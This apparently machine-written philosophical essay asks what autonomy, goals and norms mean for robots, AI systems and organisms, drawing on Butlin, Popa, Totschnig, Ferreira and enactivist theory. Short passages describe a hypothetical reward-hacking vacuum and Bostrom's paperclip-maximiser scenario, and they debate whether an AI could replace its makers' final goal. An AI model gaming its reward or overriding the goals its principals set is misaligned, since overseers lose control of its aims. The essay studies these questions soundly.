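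Barandiaran's *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour* defines adaptive behavioural autonomy as the homeostatic maintenance of "essential variables", which have to stay within limits if the system is to remain viable. The system maintains them by modulating its behaviour towards its environment, using a control process that is partly separate from its metabolism. A nervous system fits this description well. The solar robot's battery charge looks like an essential variable, but the robot has no metabolism from which its control could be separate.

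People can also govern themselves by not protecting their essential variables. A hunger striker lets her body weaken for a cause, and most observers would see this as a strong exercise of autonomy. Allostasis can explain part of it, because on Sterling's account planning can override a local signal such as hunger. But the overrides he describes serve the body's future needs, and hers doesn't. One could say that she is regulating her conduct by her values, but then we could no longer use physiology to determine what the regulation is for.

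### Smithers's objection

In *Autonomy in robots and other agents* (1997), Tim Smithers objected that researchers in AI, robotics and artificial life used "autonomous" loosely, often where a more precise word was available. He found that biology, philosophy, ethics and law shared an underlying idea of autonomy as making one's own laws. The robots of the time were at best self-regulating, and he thought they would need to make their own laws to deal with the situations that keep arising in a changing world.

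Autonomic computing is a clear example of what he had in mind. Vernon describes autonomic systems as ones that configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves. They are named after the part of the nervous system that runs the heartbeat and digestion. An administrator sets their objectives, so however well such a system regulates itself, it is in the same position as a well-ordered conquered city.

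Allostasis does not solve this problem, because although an allostatic system changes its targets as well as meeting them, its designer still decides how it should change them. The solar robot that changes its threshold from 20 to 45 per cent has in a sense replaced one law with another, but it did so by following a rule its designer wrote. The version that learns from past nights has the same problem one level up. Its designer may not know what threshold it will choose, but did decide that it should choose thresholds by the length of the night and try not to run out of power.

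Di Paolo and Iizuka think this rules out autonomy for ordinary robots. They say a designed system follows its designer's laws like a "laid down railtrack", even if the designer has allowed for changes along the way. Formosa and colleagues similarly count pre-programmed objectives against the autonomy of current AI systems. This is also a reason to doubt Muntean and Wright's first claim. Someone can think the solar robot lacks autonomy because somebody else made its rules, without confusing autonomy with agency.

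But having a highest rule that came from outside can't be enough to disqualify a system from being autonomous. The same test would disqualify people, and any acceptable definition has to include most adults. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that first determine how they learn or what they find worth changing. People can later revise many of their principles, but they do it with standards that they didn't invent from nothing.

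Di Paolo and Iizuka's more careful condition avoids this difficulty. It requires that the limits on how a system can change result partly from the system's own activity. A designer could still set up the conditions in which such a system forms and maintains itself. The solar robot fails the requirement because nothing it does can alter its learning rule or its aim of staying charged. Di Paolo and Iizuka leave open whether a system could meet the requirement without a self-producing body.

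It may be better to ask *what* a system makes laws about. Central banks, for example, differ in what they can decide for themselves. The British government sets an inflation target, and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. The US Federal Reserve chose its own target of 2 per cent in 2012, but Congress had given it the task of keeping prices stable. Both banks make real decisions, but neither decided that it should keep prices stable.

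Castelfranchi and Falcone's three-place account of autonomy handles these differences well. The learning robot is autonomous from its designer about its threshold, but not about whether to stay charged. Allostasis therefore meets Smithers's objection for some of a system's rules, but not for the rule or purpose by which the system changes the others, unless the system can change that too.

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes AI systems with regulation inspired by interoception, the body's sensing of its own internal state. It notes that theorists who tie autonomy to metabolic self-production can accept such designs as engineering analogues of bodily regulation while denying that they are autonomous. More moderate theorists may see them as a step towards a synthetic form of autonomy. The paper recommends building them either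 way because they could make embodied systems more robust and adaptive.

An engineer might have good reason to stop at that point. Vernon asks how anyone would get useful work out of a system that sets its own goals. The learning robot's fixed aim keeps it from making all of its own laws, but it also lets its owner rely on it being charged.

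## Whose goals a machine pursues

Some people would say the solar robot has the goal of staying charged, while others would say only its owner has that goal. The disagreement matters because definitions of autonomy that leave out goals tend to count too many things as autonomous, such as wind-up toys and clocks.

If autonomy requires teleology, it is still unclear what kind, because people can mean at least three things when they say that a system has a goal.

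### Three ways to have a goal

In the least demanding sense, which is descriptive and comes from Dennett, a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps people predict its behavior.

A functional reading depends on the system's history. Larry Wright, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed it for biology. Elena Popa (2020), in *Artificial Life and 'Nature's Purposes'*, illustrates it with a butterfly whose colours mimic another species. The butterfly has this pattern because earlier butterflies with it escaped predators. Avoiding predators is therefore the pattern's function, even in a butterfly that a bird eats. This explains how a trait can fail at its function without anyone having intended it to succeed.

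Not everything that persists because of its effects has a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats a well-known example in which a gas hose keeps leaking because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. Hardly anyone would say that the leak's function is to poison people. The philosopher Nicholas Shea therefore names particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback. Artefacts usually get their functions from a designer.

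Finally, a goal may be intrinsic, which means that it belongs to the system itself.

| Case | Does talk of a goal help to predict it? | What function does its history give it? | Does the goal belong to it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | Keeping a room at the set temperature | Hardly anybody thinks so |
| Robot vacuum | Somewhat; it will find a way round a chair | Cleaning floors | Doubtful, even when it recharges itself |
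| Bacterium in a sugar gradient | Somewhat | Its swimming has the function of reaching food | Yes, if staying alive is a goal of its own |

All three have a purpose on the functional reading, but having a function is not enough to make something autonomous. A heart's function is to pump blood, and nobody thinks that makes it autonomous.

### How training can produce a goal

Butlin separates the functions of parts from the goals of whole systems. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory of action, in which a system must learn to produce a behaviour in response to an internal state that tracks something in its surroundings. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and the bird learns to peck in response to that state.

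Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet, because AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts images into 1,000 categories, meets them. During training, it assigned probabilities to the categories for each picture, received the correct label and adjusted its connections. Patterns of activity that went with pictures of pandas came to produce the answer "panda". AlexNet's function is to classify images, but it isn't trying to achieve anything by doing so.

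Reinforcement learning is different. One program, DQN, learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Nobody told it the right move. A move that scores nothing may still open the way to a high score later, so the program had to learn what its moves made possible. It estimated Q(s, a), the total reward it could expect after taking action a in state s, and corrected each estimate in the direction of an error:

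error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent has just received, γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, s′ is the new state and a′ is the best action available in that state.

Suppose a simulated robot opens a door, which earns nothing, and then picks up a coin behind it for 10 points, which ends the round. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each estimate by half the error. After the first round, its estimate for picking up the coin is 5. In the second round, opening the door again earns nothing, but the error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25 because the door leads to the coin.

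Butlin calls behaviour instrumental when a system produces it for this sort of reason. He proposes that a system has a goal, and is an agent, only if its outputs result from a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. A robot with a programmed route through a maze doesn't qualify, because it has learned nothing. Neither does a program that engineers train on labelled examples to copy DQN's every move, even if the two play identically. On the descriptive reading, the copy has the same goal as DQN.

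The thermostat has no goal by this standard, and the vacuum has one only if it learned to clean in the right way. The bacterium inherited its way of swimming, so it probably has no goal. Barandiaran and colleagues would disagree, since the bacterium meets all their conditions. Butlin does not test his account on organisms, but he says it would gain some support if most animals turned out to be agents and most other organisms did not.

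Butlin attributes goals to whole systems, but this doesn't make the goals intrinsic. DQN, for example, pursues a high score because its engineers made the score its reward.

### Means, sub-goals and final goals

A machine may choose how to reach a goal without choosing the goal. A robot vacuum chooses a means when it steers left around a chair. It would choose a sub-goal if it decided to empty its bin so that it could clean properly. A final goal is one that serves no further goal. The vacuum would choose its final goal only if it could, for example, give up cleaning and start mapping the house for its own sake.

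Whether a goal is final depends on whose goal it is. Cleaning may be the vacuum's final goal, but the owner wants a clean floor for comfort or health. A machine can therefore be autonomous from its owner in choosing means and sub-goals even though everything it does serves the owner's purposes.

### Popa's argument

Popa (2021), in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems are in this position. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

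1. The autonomy that matters for agency is the pursuit of goals in changing circumstances, which takes more than running without help.
2. An artificial system's final goals come from a human project.
3. Any goals the system sets for itself are sub-goals that serve those final goals.
4. Therefore, whatever agency the system has depends on human goals.
5. Therefore, moral responsibility for its behaviour stays with humans.

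Her main example is software that monitors a person's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and suggests a helpline when it finds them. If the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. Explaining this bias requires knowing that the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help, not just how the software works. Advising the user to call someone is a sub-goal that serves the designers' final goal of improving the user's well-being.

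Popa accepts that such software has minimal agency in Barandiaran's sense, though not moral agency. This is awkward, because Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a norm of its own, and her second premise denies that machines have one. Her claim that the software behaves *as if* it had a goal fits Dennett's account better.

Floridi and Sanders would reject the first premise, because their criteria for agency don't mention goals. Popa replies that leaving out goals also leaves out the designers' intentions, which still constrain what the system does. This is a good reason to consider goals when judging responsibility, but it is less persuasive about autonomy in general, since a chatbot with a fixed list of replies can run unattended whatever its purpose. However, Popa's premise covers only the autonomy that could support agency, and she accepts that machines can have the simpler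 kind.

Finally, Popa replies to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". Their makers can't predict or control everything the machines learn to do, so it seems unfair to blame the makers for it. Popa thinks the gap appears only when people look at a machine's operations and forget its purpose. If the monitoring software wrongly concludes that a user is better and recommends nothing, and the user falls ill again, the software has failed at its task and needed better programming or training. Matthias described a toy robot that learns to run around a flat and injures a child. The robot may have served its purpose of entertaining the child, but it broke a safety norm that its designers should have taken into account.

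Knowing a machine's purpose helps show that it failed and who should repair it. It doesn't show that anyone was at fault, because even a careful team can build software that fails in a way they couldn't have foreseen. Popa accepts that people shouldn't take the blame for what they couldn't fully control. She prefers to share responsibility among designers, the professionals who judged the software suitable for a patient and the institutions that approved it. This is a sensible way to decide who must put things right, but Matthias also asked who deserves blame.

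### Human goals also have outside sources

Evolution and upbringing gave people many of their goals, so a goal doesn't belong to somebody else just because it came from outside. Popa's best reply, in her 2020 paper, is that explaining an artificial creature's behaviour leads back to the researchers who built it, whereas explaining why birds migrate never leads to somebody who wanted them to, because natural selection has no intentions. She thinks this remains true when engineers use programs that imitate evolution, because a person still decides what to select for. In a system that Karl Sims described in 1991, for example, the programmer picked the most pleasing images and the program bred the next generation from them.

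Popa considers an objection drawn from the philosopher Kingma, who observes that cows survived and reproduced because they gave people more milk than their calves needed. Human choice shaped this trait, yet it still seems to have a biological function. Kingma adds that cows could equally be said to have domesticated humans, since human adults came to digest milk. Popa replies that breeders adapted existing traits to their own purposes, whereas the cows did not intend to change humans.

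A breeder has intentions and natural selection does not, but that difference probably doesn't settle whose goal an animal pursues. A dairy cow's hunger is no less her own because a breeder chose her ancestors. If parents plan from their daughter's birth that she will run the family firm, and at forty she runs it because she finds the work worthwhile, few people would say that the goal is still only her parents'.

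Popa could answer that the daughter was able to examine the plan and reject it, while the monitoring software can't reconsider whether to care about mental health. That is a better reply, but it makes the ability to revise a goal more important than where the goal came from. Some philosophers give history more weight. Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy even if it had every capacity that moral agency requires.

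### Goals that nobody intended

Training can also give a machine a goal that no human had. Suppose a robot vacuum learns by earning a reward for every gram of dirt it picks up. It may learn to tip out its bin and collect the same dirt again. Its manufacturer wanted clean floors, and tipping out the bin doesn't help clean them, so it isn't a sub-goal of what the manufacturer wanted. On Butlin's account, the vacuum's goal is whatever reward its learning process promoted, which in this case is dirt collected.

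Popa could say that this goal still came from a human project, because people chose the reward and chose it badly. That is true only in the sense that people caused the goal, since they did not have it themselves. Her conclusion about responsibility still holds, because a manufacturer can be as responsible for a careless choice of reward as for a careless choice of brakes. Her account of the machine's behaviour works less well, because someone who knows only what the manufacturer wanted will not expect dirt on the carpet.

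It isn't always clear whether a machine has acquired a new goal or is failing at an old one. Suppose the vacuum was rewarded for reaching a dock that always stood beside a lamp, and its owner now moves the dock. If the vacuum drives to the lamp, an observer can predict it best by saying that it wants to reach the lamp, so on the descriptive reading that is its goal. On the functional reading, its steering probably has the function of reaching the dock, because reaching the dock earned the reward. In that case the vacuum has made a mistake, like a bird that pecks at a red bead.

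### Whether a machine could revise its final goal

Popa's third premise would also fail if a machine could replace the final goal its makers gave it. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) calls this capacity "full autonomy" and argues that it is possible in principle, though he doesn't claim that anyone can build such a machine today.

He disputes an argument that he attributes to Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. They argue, on his reading, that a rational agent will never choose to give up its final goal, because it judges every action by that goal and giving it up would make the agent less likely to achieve it. In Bostrom's scenario, a superhuman AI with the goal of making paper clips turns the entire universe into them. The same reasoning offers some hope, because an AI with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too.

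People seem to change their final goals, as when someone leaves a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the argument reply that such a person never had a single final goal, only a muddle of instincts and social influences. Totschnig concedes that this is probably true in some cases. His main objection to the argument is that an agent's goal depends on how it understands the world.

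The meaning of a goal depends on how the agent understands the world. If an AI told to make paper clips has used up all the paper, and all the people who might clip it, it is unclear whether the objects it makes are still paper clips. A precise technical specification would not remove the difficulty, because technical terms rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given instructions today about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what to do with those instructions. Totschnig concludes that an AI which keeps reinterpreting its goal is, in effect, determining that goal for itself.

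This seems to go too far, because an AI that asks what its makers' words mean is still trying to follow them. Similarly, a court that interprets an old constitution may have great power over what the law turns out to require, but it doesn't have the authority to write a new constitution.

Totschnig's other argument assumes that a general AI would understand both itself and the world. It would then know that a goal has force only if some value supports it, and it would adopt only goals that it found valid. He considers this argument incontrovertible.

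The weak point of Totschnig's argument is the step from understanding to motivation. An anthropologist can understand why a community forbids a food and still eat it at home. An AI could likewise understand how people justify their goals and have no motivation to justify its own. Bostrom holds that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal, so he would say that Totschnig has assumed what he needs to prove. The Ethics Blog (Uppsala University, 2022) raises the related worry that Totschnig is projecting human self-images onto AI.

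In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020), the computer scientist Louise Dennis gives a simpler reason to reject the claim that goals stay fixed. No agent has a perfect model of the world, so it might do something that changes its own goal without having predicted the change. An agent that is short of time may also settle for an action that is good enough, and agents of some designs might even change their goals deliberately. The accidental changes don't support Totschnig's position much, because an agent whose goals change by accident hasn't governed itself, just as a person whose values change after a blow to the head hasn't governed herself.

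Dennis also doubts that full autonomy requires a changeable final goal. She imagines a system whose fixed aim is to serve humanity. It makes paper clips until there are enough, then turns to something else people need. She thinks many people would call it fully autonomous. If she is right, Popa's third premise could be true of a machine without making it much less autonomous than a person. Many human choices also serve broad aims, such as being happy, that nobody remembers choosing.

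### Who can withdraw the authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, classifies agents by whether anyone holds a mandate over them, not by where their goals came from. A mandate is an authorisation that specifies what an agent may do on someone's behalf, and that person can revoke it. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer works under a mandate, so its agency is delegated. An agent is autonomous if nobody holds a mandate over it, even if its goals came from outside. His example is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. Ferreira, who works at Wyrde AI, offers this as a theory and reports no experiments.

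He distinguishes the mandate from ownership. The owner keeps the agent running and can shut it down, while the principal can withdraw the agent's authority to act. A software vendor may own an agent that acts under a customer's mandate. The agent answers to the principal while the mandate lasts. If nobody holds a mandate, the owner is responsible.

This avoids the trouble over evolution and upbringing, because it applies to people and machines in the same way. An employee may care about the firm's success as much as her employer does, but at work she still acts under an authority that the employer can withdraw. Ferreira's account also explains some cases that Popa's handles badly. If an insurer used the mental-health software to find customers to drop, the insurer's authorisation, not the designers' kind intentions, would show what the software was doing and who should answer for it.

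Popa's account works better when the design is at fault. A patient who authorises the monitoring software is the principal in Ferreira's sense, but it would be unfair to hold the patient responsible if the software learned to miss the signs of a relapse.

As an account of self-rule, the mandate has a more basic problem, which is that we can learn little from it about whether an agent can make its own laws. The game-playing program counts as autonomous although it can only try to win, a goal its designers chose. Totschnig would say it lacks full autonomy. A delegated agent could also become autonomous with no change in its code, if the customer cancelled the mandate and the vendor left the agent running. This makes sense if autonomy means freedom from another's authority, which is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-directedness.

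### Goals that belong to a body

In *Robotics, Philosophy and the Problems of Autonomy*, Haselager (2005) thought that roboticists and philosophers meant such different things by "autonomy" that they couldn't easily debate it. As common ground, he proposed asking what makes a goal genuinely one's own. His answer was that goals belong to a system because of its body's continuing effort to stay stable.

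This avoids asking who first supplied the goal. The bacterium didn't choose to need sugar, but it can't keep itself going without food, so reaching sugar is its own goal, whereas warming the room is not the thermostat's own goal. Clean floors do nothing for the vacuum's body, but charging keeps it running. Recharging is therefore the better candidate for a goal of its own, though a weak one, since a flat battery does the vacuum no harm and it works again once someone charges it.

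Haselager's proposal also leaves room for artificial systems. If engineers built a robot that had to keep its own body stable, the goals arising from that need could be the robot's own. Popa would presumably reply that the robot's need to maintain itself was part of somebody's research project. But that reply isn't decisive if a dairy cow's hunger is her own even though people bred her to produce milk.

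Goals that have little to do with the body are harder to explain. A mathematician who skips meals to finish a proof pursues a goal that seems as much her own as her hunger, even though it works against her bodily stability. Haselager could say that having a body to maintain first gives a creature something at stake, and that its other goals grow out of this. That would need an account of how keeping oneself going creates a standard of success. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) describes biologists and philosophers as looking for such an account in the biological autonomy of organisms.

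Herrera Pérez and Ziemke, writing in the same 2007 journal issue as Muntean and Wright, drew on Aristotle to discuss purposes and mechanisms. Aristotle explained things by four kinds of cause: what a thing is made of, its form, what produces it, and what it is for. For the robot vacuum, these are roughly its plastic and metal, its design, the factory that assembled it, and clean floors. None of the four rules out the others, so a complete account of the motors doesn't show that the vacuum has no purpose.

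Aristotle thought that in natural things the form, the source of change and the purpose often coincide. A growing oak develops by its own activity into the kind of thing it is, and becoming a mature oak is also the purpose of its growth. In a robot vacuum the three are separate, because engineers designed it, a factory built it and a householder wants the floor clean. Aristotle also mentioned a buried wooden bed. If it sprouted, it would produce a tree and not another bed, because the wood has a tendency to grow and the carpenter only imposed the shape.

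Herrera Pérez and Ziemke drew parallels between Aristotle's four causes and the theory of self-producing systems, and suggested that designers of autonomous robots should consider how to integrate the causes. One way would be to build a robot whose purpose came from the same internal organisation that kept it in existence. An engineer could use Aristotle's scheme to describe such a robot, but not to work out how to build it.

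## Norms that arise from self-maintenance

Haselager traced a system's own goals to its body's effort to stay stable, but this does not explain how that effort could create a standard of success. Theorists of biological autonomy answer that a living thing exists only because of what it does, so its activity can go well or badly for it even if nobody judges it.

Norms that arise from self-maintenance are probably the best case for thinking that autonomy requires normativity. Self-rule requires a rule, and something that only meets other people's standards is ruled by those people. If organisms have a standard that nobody gave them, then they, unlike most robots, have a law of their own in a fairly literal sense.

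### How a cell makes itself

The argument starts from autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term for self-production. In a living cell it works roughly as follows:

1. Sugar enters through the membrane.
2. Enzymes break the sugar down and capture some of its energy.
3. The cell uses that energy to build new enzymes and new lipids, the fatty molecules of the membrane.
4. The new enzymes replace worn-out ones, and the lipids repair the membrane.
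5. The membrane keeps the enzymes and sugar close enough together to react, so the second step can continue.

This kind of loop is called operational closure. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein and colleagues (2022) call a network closed if each process in it enables at least one other and depends on at least one other. A closed network can still depend on things outside it. An alga needs sunlight to live, for example, but the sun is outside its network because the alga does nothing to keep the sun shining.

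Precariousness means that each process would run down without the rest. A loop can be closed without being precarious. For example, three programs on a computer might each restart the next one whenever it stops. If all three stop, they remain intact on the disk, and somebody can start them again next year. By contrast, an enzyme outside its cell eventually falls apart, and nothing replaces it.

Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008) explain in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* that Stuart Kauffman described the same circle in terms of energy. Energy does useful work only if something constrains where it goes, and building such constraints takes work. A cell does the work of building its own constraints, whereas a steam engine depends on a cylinder that somebody else built.

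Maturana and Varela called organisms "autopoietic machines" and explicitly tried to avoid teleology. Moreno and colleagues note that Varela changed his mind near the end of his life. He moved closer to Kant, who had described an organism as a natural purpose, in which the parts exist by means of each other and for the sake of the whole. Varela liked the example of sucrose, which is food for a bacterium because of how the bacterium keeps itself going, not because of anything in the molecule's structure.

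### Flames and bacteria

A candle flame helps to keep itself going. Its heat melts the wax and turns it into the vapour that burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Mark Bickhard calls this self-maintenance. But the flame has only one way of maintaining itself, so when the wax runs low, it can't burn more slowly or move to another candle.

A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and tumbles when the concentration falls, which points it in a new direction. Swimming helps it only when it is heading toward more sugar, so it has to switch between the two activities as conditions change. Bickhard calls this recursive self-maintenance, because the bacterium maintains its ability to maintain itself.

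In Bickhard's view, anything that helps such a system to persist serves a function for it. The flame's heat therefore has a function, but only the bacterium can make something like a mistake, such as swimming towards saccharin, which doesn't feed it.

To switch in this way, a system needs what Bickhard called in 2004 an internal "infrastructure" that channels energy towards the system's own maintenance. Moreno and colleagues build on this, and distinguish the constitutive processes that produce a cell from the interactive ones that control its dealings with its surroundings. For example, cells pump ions across their membranes against the direction they would drift. This uses energy, but without it water could flood in and burst the cell. The pumps depend on the cell's chemistry, which would soon stop without them.

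### Why bare self-production isn't enough

In 2005 Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out a gap in the original theory of autopoiesis. The theory's only standard is whether a system produces itself, and a system meets that standard completely until it dies. By that standard, a starving cell is no worse off than a well-fed one.

Suppose a cell has 10 units of stored energy, uses 2 a minute and absorbs 1 a minute where it is. Its store falls by 1 a minute, so it will die after ten minutes. At the ninth minute it is still producing itself, so by the standard of bare autopoiesis it is doing as well as it was at the first.

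Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity. An adaptive system can tell, at least in some circumstances, whether it is heading towards or away from the boundary at which it would cease to exist, and it acts to reverse course if it is heading towards it. An adaptive version of the cell might respond to the fall in its store after four minutes, when it has 6 units left, by moving to a spot where it absorbs 3 units a minute. Its store then rises by 1 unit a minute. This cell treats a falling store as worse than a rising one while it is still well within its limits, much as an allostatic system acts before an error appears.

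Adaptivity makes it possible for things to go better or worse for a self-producing system. Moreno and Mossio likewise count such a system as fully autonomous only if it is adaptive.

### The argument in premises

The case against ordinary robots can now be set out as follows:

1. Some systems exist only through their own activity.
2. For such a system, some outcomes support its existence and others end it.
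3. Those outcomes are good or bad for the system itself.
4. An ordinary robot exists whether or not it operates.
5. Therefore the standards by which the robot succeeds or fails come from outside it.

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who compared animals with a target-seeking torpedo. Froese and Ziemke (2009) explain in *Enactive artificial intelligence* that, for Jonas, a feedback mechanism exists equally whether it is running or at rest, whereas an organism must stay active to exist at all. Because it could cease to exist, it has something to be concerned about. Froese and Ziemke call the organism's way of existing "being by doing" and the machine's "being by being".

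The conclusion doesn't quite follow. The first three premises make self-maintenance one source of norms, but the fifth step requires it to be the only source, or at least the only one a robot might have had. Froese and Ziemke concede that it isn't logically necessary to ground a creature's perspective in its precarious metabolism, and they ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is reasonable, but it means that a robot with some other source of norms would be a counterexample.

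### The candle flame

A candle flame exists only through its own activity. The first three premises therefore imply that a draught that blows it out is bad for the flame, which hardly anybody believes.

Moreno and colleagues accept that a flame can recover from a small puff of air, but they say it merely reacts. They report that Howard Pattee holds a similar view and requires a system to select between alternatives. By that standard, a tree that springs back after a gust hasn't actively compensated for it, because physical laws allowed only one next state. On this view, the first premise should cover only systems that both exist through their own activity and regulate it.

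The amendment excludes the flame and explains which systems can respond to a standard, but it is less clear why being able to respond should make an outcome bad. A patient under general anaesthetic can do nothing about a surgeon's mistake. Defenders can say that she is still adaptive, since her body keeps regulating its chemistry. However, the mistake seems bad for her because it injures her, not because some part of her might have reacted to it.

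### A robot that must recharge or perish

The robot vacuum is an easy case for Jonas, because a flat battery does it no lasting harm. But an engineer could fit it with a vial of acid that breaks and dissolves its circuits if the battery runs out. The vacuum would then exist only as long as it kept returning to its dock, so the fourth premise would be false of it. Yet it would be strange if the vial had given the machine a good of its own.

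Defenders can reply that the vacuum is precarious only as a whole. Its wheels don't produce its battery, and its brush doesn't decay because the motor has stopped. It lacks closure, so the argument doesn't apply to it. This reply is consistent with the definitions, but it makes Jonas's contrast less important, because the threat of extinction is no longer enough to create concern.

The contrast between organisms and robots is less sharp than it seems, because some organisms can also persist while at rest. Certain bacteria survive harsh conditions as spores, whose metabolism almost stops, and laboratories keep living bacteria in freezers for years. These cells slowly deteriorate and must eventually resume their activity or die, but an unused robot deteriorates too.

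| System | Does it exist only through its own activity? | Do its parts produce each other? | Does it change what it does when things get worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | Partly; its heat releases the vapour that burns | No |
| Self-producing cell without adaptivity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bacterium | Yes, apart from dormant spells | Yes | Yes |
| Robot vacuum | No | No | Yes, when its battery runs low |
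| Robot vacuum with the acid vial | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the bacterium meets all three conditions. Requiring all three is consistent and excludes the awkward cases, but a sceptic may suspect that theorists chose the conditions because organisms meet them.

### Bees that die for the hive

A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and some bacteria destroy themselves when a virus infects them, which protects their neighbours. These behaviours don't look like failures, but they would be if everything an organism does were judged by whether it helps that organism survive. Ordinary reproduction raises the same problem less dramatically, because it uses the parent's energy and does nothing to maintain the parent.

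One response is to treat the whole hive as the system that maintains itself. Stinging helps maintain the hive, so it succeeds by the hive's standard. But then the norm belongs to the hive, and the bee is following a law that is not its own. This response also makes norms depend on where one draws the system's boundary, which was already a problem for the numerical measures of self-determination.

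The alternative is to accept that some purposes don't serve survival. Norms may begin with self-maintenance and later become independent of it, as they seem to have done in the hunger striker. This is more plausible, but it weakens the argument about robots. If a person can have norms of her own that don't serve her survival, we need a further argument to show that a machine can't have norms that never served its survival.

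### From "helps it persist" to "ought"

A bacterium has to find sugar if it is to survive, but it also has to avoid sugar if it is to die. An account that bases norms on self-maintenance needs a reason why only the first requirement sets a standard for the bacterium.

Defenders say that the bacterium's activity is part of why the bacterium exists, whereas nothing exists because it tends to destroy itself. This is a good reason to single out survival. It also deals with the case of the leaking gas hose. The leak helps to preserve itself by poisoning repairers, but it doesn't produce the hose or the gas, so it has no closed network to maintain.

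Still, the fact that an effect explains why something exists doesn't show that the thing ought to have that effect. *Living systems* raises a related objection from within the tradition. It compares enactive theorists with followers of the original autopoietic theory. Both groups start from the same observation about how organisms and environments affect each other, but the paper argues that this observation doesn't justify the teleological concepts the enactive theorists add.

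Those who hold that self-maintenance gives rise to norms can defend a weaker claim. Normativity requires only a standard of success or failure, and a bacterium that swims into poison has failed by a standard closely tied to what it is, even if it had no duty to survive. But this weaker claim may no longer show why a standard tied to a thing's existence has more authority over it than one tied to its design.

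Moss, a philosopher of biology, asks in *Normativity, Autonomy, and Agency* (2024) whether norms begin only with the living cell or whether a consistent naturalist should also look for their precursors in lifeless matter. Either answer raises a difficulty for the argument that norms arise from self-maintenance. If norms begin with the cell, someone has to explain how chemistry gave rise to them. If they began earlier, even a candle flame may have a trace of normativity.

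### Does biology need agents?

Some biologists doubt the whole approach. In *Biological agency*, published in the Journal of Evolutionary Biology in 2025, DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain the agency of organisms. They call it theoretically unsound and find no evidence that it could advance experimental research. They think the same phenomena are better explained by the familiar idea that natural selection has produced complex feedback mechanisms that work at many scales.

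This objection is a more serious problem for some theorists than for others. The argument from self-maintenance doesn't require agency to be inexplicable. Phase transitions, such as water freezing, are real even though molecular interactions explain them, and a bacterium's norms could be real in the same way.

However, compatibility with mechanisms isn't enough reason to believe in norms. In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda proposes that a scientifically respectable account of agency must locate agency among the causes in the natural world and show that explanations can't do without agency. If DiFrisco and Gawne are right about feedback and selection, an account based on self-maintenance could meet the first condition but fail the second.

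Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give a more moderate defence of goals in biology. Explanations that mention goals can be briefer than ones that spell out every step, and they can suggest hypotheses about how something works, though they risk leaving things out. This would justify talking about a bacterium's goals, but also a robot's, for much the same reason. The philosopher Samir Okasha told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different*, 2026) that one should distinguish organisms that really are agents from ones that merely act as if they were. The argument from self-maintenance works only if organisms really are agents.

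### Habits as a second source of norms

Perhaps a machine could have norms of its own without a metabolism. Kiverstein and colleagues take up Di Paolo's suggestion that engineers could build robots that acquire habits. A habit such as drinking coffee every morning sustains itself, because repeating it keeps stable the patterns in the brain, muscles and surroundings that make it possible. It is also precarious, since it fades if the person stops.

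Kiverstein and colleagues call a network of such habits sensorimotor autonomy. They think it can ground norms much as metabolism does. A situation is good or bad for a robot according to whether it helps sustain the robot's established ways of acting. If this is right, an artificial system could have a point of view without producing its own body or needing a designer's list of what matters.

Their example of smoking shows the appeal and the difficulty of this idea. The idea explains how someone can care about things that don't help her survive, which was the problem that the bees and the hunger striker raised. But the cigarette that sustains the habit also harms the smoker, and a smoker who is trying to quit would hardly call the habit's standard her own.

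A version of the flame problem also applies to habits. A path across a field stays clear because people walk on it, and they walk on it because it is clear. The pattern sustains itself and would disappear without use, yet an overgrown path hasn't failed at anything. Kiverstein and colleagues can answer that a path doesn't regulate itself, whereas an agent with many habits adjusts them to each other and to its circumstances. So habits, like self-production, need adaptivity to give rise to norms.

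They hope to model all this with the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. The principle starts from the idea that a system which keeps its organisation stays within a limited range of states. The "surprise" of a state s is greater the less probable that state is for the system:

surprise = −ln p(s)

If a fish is in water with probability 0.999, being there has a surprise of about 0.001, while being on the deck of a boat has a surprise of about 6.9. An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider too many possible causes of what it senses. It can in principle calculate free energy, which is never lower than surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too.

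The free energy principle applies to far too many systems. Two pendulums hanging from the same beam can synchronise, and a physicist can describe them as minimising free energy. Kiverstein and colleagues therefore distinguish "mere" active inference, which covers the pendulums, from "adaptive" active inference, in which a system chooses between possible sequences of actions based on the free energy it expects from each. Such a system balances getting what it prefers against learning more about its situation.

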